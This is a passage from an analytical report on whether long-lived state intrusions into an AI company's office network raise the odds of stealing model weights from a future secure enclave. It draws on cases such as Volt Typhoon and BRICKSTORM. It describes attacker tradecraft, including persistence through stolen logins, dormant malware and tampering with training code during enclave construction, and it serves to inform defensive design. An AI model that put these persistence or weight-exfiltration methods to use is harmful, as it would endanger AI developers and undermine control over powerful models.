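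In five of the seven failures, the intruders crossed over a live network connection. An air gap without mistakes would block those five routes, but the South Korean intranet was also supposed to be cut off from the internet. In the Polish case, the heat plant's owner could have changed the default password on its controller, but the setting that let a wind farm's router reach that controller was in a network that the grid operator managed.

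## How much an early foothold adds

The intruders who shut down the turbine at the smaller Polish heat and power plant had begun scanning the private mobile network only 11 days earlier, so they crossed a barrier without years of preparation. Similarly, an attacker who breaks into an AI company after its enclave opens might do as well as one who has been in the office network for years. In that case, the early intrusion would add nothing, no matter how weak the enclave is.

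### The added chance

Three probabilities determine how much the early foothold adds:

- **f** is the chance that the foothold survives until the enclave is in use.
- **r** is the chance that an attacker with a surviving foothold gets the weights.
- **n** is the chance that an attacker who starts only when the enclave opens gets the weights.

An attacker who enters early keeps the foothold with probability f and then has chance r. Otherwise, the attacker has to start again and has chance n. The total is f × r + (1 − f) × n. An attacker who waited has chance n, so entering early adds:

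**f × (r − n)**

With f = 0.5, r = 0.3 and n = 0.2, the early attacker succeeds 25% of the time and the late one 20%, so the early foothold adds 5 percentage points.

This assumes that an attacker who loses the foothold is no worse off than one who waited. A company that discovers an intruder may strengthen its enclave. If that cut a returning attacker's chance of success from 20% to 15%, the gain from an early foothold would halve to 2.5 percentage points. But an evicted intruder still has every document they copied, which could make a second attempt easier.

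### Three designs compared

Nobody has measured r or n for an AI company, so the numbers here are only illustrative. In each case f is 0.5, because the foothold is in the same office network whichever design the company chooses.

| Design | r | n | Chance after entering early | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment of a shared cloud | 70% | 64% | 67% | 3 points |
| Separate cluster with shared logins and staff | 30% | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
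| Air-gapped enclave with its own staff and devices | 4% | 2% | 3% | 1 point |

An early foothold adds little in the shared cloud, because an administrator's login stolen last week works as well as one stolen three years ago. It can help more in the separate cluster, where an early intruder may already control the accounts that the company will allow into it. Early and late attackers both usually fail against the air-gapped enclave.

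The early foothold still raises the chance of theft from the air-gapped enclave by half, from 2% to 3%. But moving the weights to the enclave reduces the risk far more than evicting the intruder does. If the weights stay in the shared cloud, evicting the intruder from the office lowers the chance of theft from 67% to 64%. Moving them to the enclave lowers it to 3%, even with the intruder still in the office.

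For the separate cluster, changing one input at a time by 10 percentage points gives these gains:

| Input | Gain if 10 points lower | Gain if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| f, survival of the foothold | 4 points | 6 points |
| r, success with a foothold | 0 | 10 points |
| n, success after a late start | 10 points | 0 |

A change in r or n therefore changes the result five times as much as an equal change in f. However, f could plausibly be almost anything between 0 and 1, and the gain varies from 0 to 10 points across that range.

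### How long state intruders stay

A foothold gained in December 2026 has to last between 13 months and three years to be useful by the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. That figure includes intrusions by ransomware gangs, who often announce themselves to demand payment. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

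Some groups keep their access much longer. BRICKSTORM is a back door that suspected Chinese intruders install on firewalls, servers that run virtual machines, and other equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) puts the average stay at 393 days. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (CISA, 2025) describes one organization that the intruders entered in April 2024. They kept their access until at least September 3, 2025, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On VMware 'Brickstorm' Attacks*.

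Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, breaks into American power, water, transport and communications companies. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), written with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies, reports signs of footholds lasting at least five years at some victims. From February to November 2023, the group probably spent more than 300 days in the office network of a small Massachusetts utility, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, according to ITPro's *300 days under the radar*. Velvet Ant, a group linked to China, kept its access even longer. The security firm Sygnia found that it had had access to a large organization's isolated network since 2016, according to Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* (2026).

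These figures give a rough range for f if an intruder has the same chance of losing access every day:

| Assumed length of stay | Chance of lasting 13 months | Chance of lasting three years |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases | 11% | 0.2% |
| Average of 393 days, as with BRICKSTORM | 37% | 6% |
| Average of five years | 81% | 55% |

The last row assumes a case that favors the attacker, because CISA found five-year footholds at some victims and did not report five years as the average. If f were 6%, the gain for the separate cluster would fall from 5 points to 0.6.

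Assuming a constant daily chance of detection probably makes long stays look too rare, because an intruder who has gone unnoticed for a year may have found a place where nobody looks. A state can also keep several footholds. The BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked from one infected device and kept two or more others as backups. If three footholds each had an independent 11% chance of lasting 13 months, there would be a 29% chance that at least one survived. The real chance may be lower, because one investigation might find all three.

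### Intruders whom nobody has found

Published dwell times include only intruders whom someone eventually found. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws its figures from the firm's investigations, which start only when someone notices a problem.

Suppose state intruders enter ten companies, and six of the companies find their intruder after 100 days while the other four never do. Four of the ten footholds would last three years, so f would be at least 0.4. But the published median would be 100 days, which would suggest that almost no foothold lasts that long.

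Littleton found its intruder after receiving intelligence from the FBI and installing new monitoring software, according to the SANS Institute. A utility without that help might still have the intruder. Across Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims first learned of the intrusion from an outside organization 34% of the time and from the attacker 14% of the time, though a spy has no reason to tell the victim.

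Robert Lee, chief executive of Dragos, said "we will never find" some of the sites Volt Typhoon compromised, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. His company sells the monitoring software that Littleton installed, and he was most pessimistic about water utilities, which have far less money for security than an AI company. But attackers are also getting better at hiding. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the group has hidden its most sensitive intrusions behind a constantly rotating set of relays. Blocking one suspicious address may therefore achieve little.

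Investigators may also underestimate the stays they do measure, because many companies delete their logs after 90 days. But the shortest stays are missing too, which biases the figures upward, because a company has no reason to call Mandiant about an intrusion that its own staff end within an hour.

### What ends a foothold

Ordinary turnover of equipment and staff removes some intruders before anyone looks for them. If the invented company replaces laptops every three years, an intruder who stays on the recruiter's laptop will probably lose access before the end of 2029, and sooner if the recruiter leaves. A capable intruder avoids this by moving to a more permanent foothold.

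| Event | Access it ends | Access that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| The company replaces a laptop | Malware on that laptop | Copied logins, and malware on firewalls or storage devices |
| Staff change their passwords | Passwords the intruder already has | The ability to steal the new ones |
| An employee leaves | That employee's account, if the company closes it | Other accounts the intruder has stolen or created |
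| The company removes malware it has found | That malware | Hidden backups, and access through a supplier |

Volt Typhoon relies mainly on valid logins and rarely on malware. At one victim, it probably copied the directory database, which holds accounts and hashed passwords, from three servers over four years. At another, it copied the database twice in nine months. Changing passwords once would not have kept the group out for long.

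Discovering an intrusion doesn't always end it. The Hacker News (2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that had been in a victim's network for at least 18 months. After the first clean-up, the group used stolen administrator logins to reach the firewall, turned on remote access and installed new malware on a storage device. Investigators then found that the group had also broken into the outside firm that managed the victim's IT, and they believe the group first got in through that firm.

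In a case that Yoder and colleagues investigated, the intruders planted a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had begun its own investigation, and set it to stay inactive until a date months away. If an AI company declared its office clean during such a pause and began moving into its enclave, the malware could become active during the move.

Littleton apparently had more success. According to Dragos, the utility removed the intruders and then changed its network's layout, so that what they had learned about the old one no longer helped them. An AI company can likewise change its enclave's design after discovering that an intruder has read the plans.

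### Presence during construction

A long stay does not guarantee a high r. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack* summarizes an article that says segmentation kept Littleton's intruders from compromising its control network. The barrier may have been weaker than that suggests, because Dragos says one of the utility's earlier problems was that office and control traffic shared a network. Dragos also found the intruders active close to the control equipment. Elsewhere, CISA confirmed that Volt Typhoon had moved into one control system and was in a position to enter a second.

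An early foothold matters only if it gives the attacker something they could not get by breaking in later. The best opportunity comes while the company is building the enclave and still doing much of the work in its office network.

| Stage of construction | What an intruder in the office can do | Whether a late attacker can do it too |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Read drawings, network diagrams and planned exceptions | Yes, if copies remain in the office |
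| Ordering equipment | Learn what each supplier will deliver, and when | Only for later orders |
| Choosing staff | Identify future administrators and approach them before they receive special training | They can find the names, but the staff may be more careful |
| First import of software | Alter code before the company makes its protected reference copy | Only through later updates |
| Creating accounts | Add a false engineer to the first list | Only when the list changes |

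State intruders look for this kind of information. Volt Typhoon opened folders containing construction drawings at one victim and collected diagrams and documents about control equipment at another. It also targeted the personal email of important network and IT staff, and examined administrators' browser data partly to learn of network changes that might end its access. The BRICKSTORM intruders read the mailboxes of developers and system administrators and downloaded source code. At one organization, they appear to have run a tool that extracts every login from a password vault.

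Most of these cases involved networks that were already running. They show that intruders want plans and names, but they don't show how much this information would help against a new enclave. Plans and names tend to stay in the office after construction ends, so an attacker who gets in then can often still find them.

The position in the company's tools is harder to recover. An intruder who alters the training code before the first import can have a program already inside the enclave when it opens. A late attacker has to slip a change into an update, which reviewers can compare with the reference copy. This advantage probably accounts for much of any real difference between r and n.

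Clean build machines and in-person enrollment reduce that difference even if nobody finds the intruder. If these measures cut r for the separate cluster from 30% to 22%, the gain from an early foothold would fall from 5 percentage points to 1.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues already assumes that the attacker has "access developed over decades". A company that met that standard would be defending against r, not n, so it would need no separate defense against early footholds.

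### If late entry is easy

An early foothold adds little if an attacker can get another one whenever they need it. Suppose that an attacker who starts on opening day has a 90% chance of entering the office network within a few months, and that a late foothold is as useful as an early one. For the separate cluster, n would be 90% of 30%, or 27%, and the early foothold would add 1.5 points.

A 90% chance is plausible for a capable state. CISA's testers took over large office networks at all three organizations described earlier. Kutscher reports that in 2025 attackers began exploiting software flaws an estimated seven days, on average, before a fix was available, and installing updates promptly cannot stop an attack that comes before the fix.

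States can also assign the break-in to specialists. Dragos (2026) describes a group called SYLVANITE that gets into industrial companies and hands its footholds to a group linked to Volt Typhoon. A team that wanted an AI model's weights might therefore get access to the office network without spending years there itself.

The attacker could also enter when construction begins, instead of in 2026 or on opening day. Suppose they have an 80% chance of getting in soon enough to have all the advantages of an early intruder. If they succeed 30% of the time when they enter soon enough and 20% when they don't, their total chance of stealing the weights from the separate cluster is 28%. A foothold since 2026 would raise this by only one percentage point. An AI company that wants to limit the advantage of early entry should therefore search its office network most thoroughly just before and during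 construction.

Volt Typhoon's behavior, by contrast, suggests that an early foothold is valuable. After obtaining logins, the group does little except explore and renew its access, sometimes for years. It probably wouldn't do this if it thought it could easily return at any time. But CISA and its partners believe that the group is preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war. A saboteur may need to act within hours, which leaves no time for a new break-in. Someone stealing weights can usually spend weeks getting in, so access held in advance may be worth less to them.

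Delay still hurts the thief, but f × (r − n) leaves this out because it measures only whether the theft succeeds. Suppose both attackers would eventually get the weights, but the early one needs one month after the enclave opens and the late one needs eight. The early attacker then gets the model seven months sooner, and the company may replace it with a better one during that time.
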